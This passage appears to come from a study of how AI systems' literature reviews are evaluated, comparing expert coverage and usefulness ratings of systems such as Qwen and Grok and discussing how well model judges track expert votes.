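| Grok 4 | 887 | 780 | 778 | 799 |

Experts rated Qwen and Grok almost equally on coverage, with Grok slightly ahead. But Qwen led in overall usefulness, and on the usual Elo scale its lead implies that experts would prefer its draft to Grok's in about 86% of comparisons. Qwen's much higher ratings for structure and research suggestions probably explain this preference. If a completeness score were equal for the two systems, an evaluator who tested it against overall preference would conclude that it had failed, even though experts also judged their coverage nearly equal.

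Votes on coverage and overall usefulness still ranked the nine AI systems similarly, agreeing on 31 of 36 pairs (tau 0.72). This may overstate the connection, because the same person cast all five votes and a good overall impression could have influenced the vote on coverage. The coverage vote is also about which papers a review cites, and a review can cite the right papers but leave out their most important findings. Scores based on a key that lists findings could therefore differ from these votes without being wrong.

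Model judges ranked the systems quite differently from the experts, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.47. Zhao and colleagues built a judge guided by the experts' past votes, which raised the correlation to about 0.79 for overall usefulness. For a completeness score, the votes on coverage would be a better guide, because a judge calibrated to overall usefulness could give Qwen a higher coverage score for its clearer structure and stronger suggestions.
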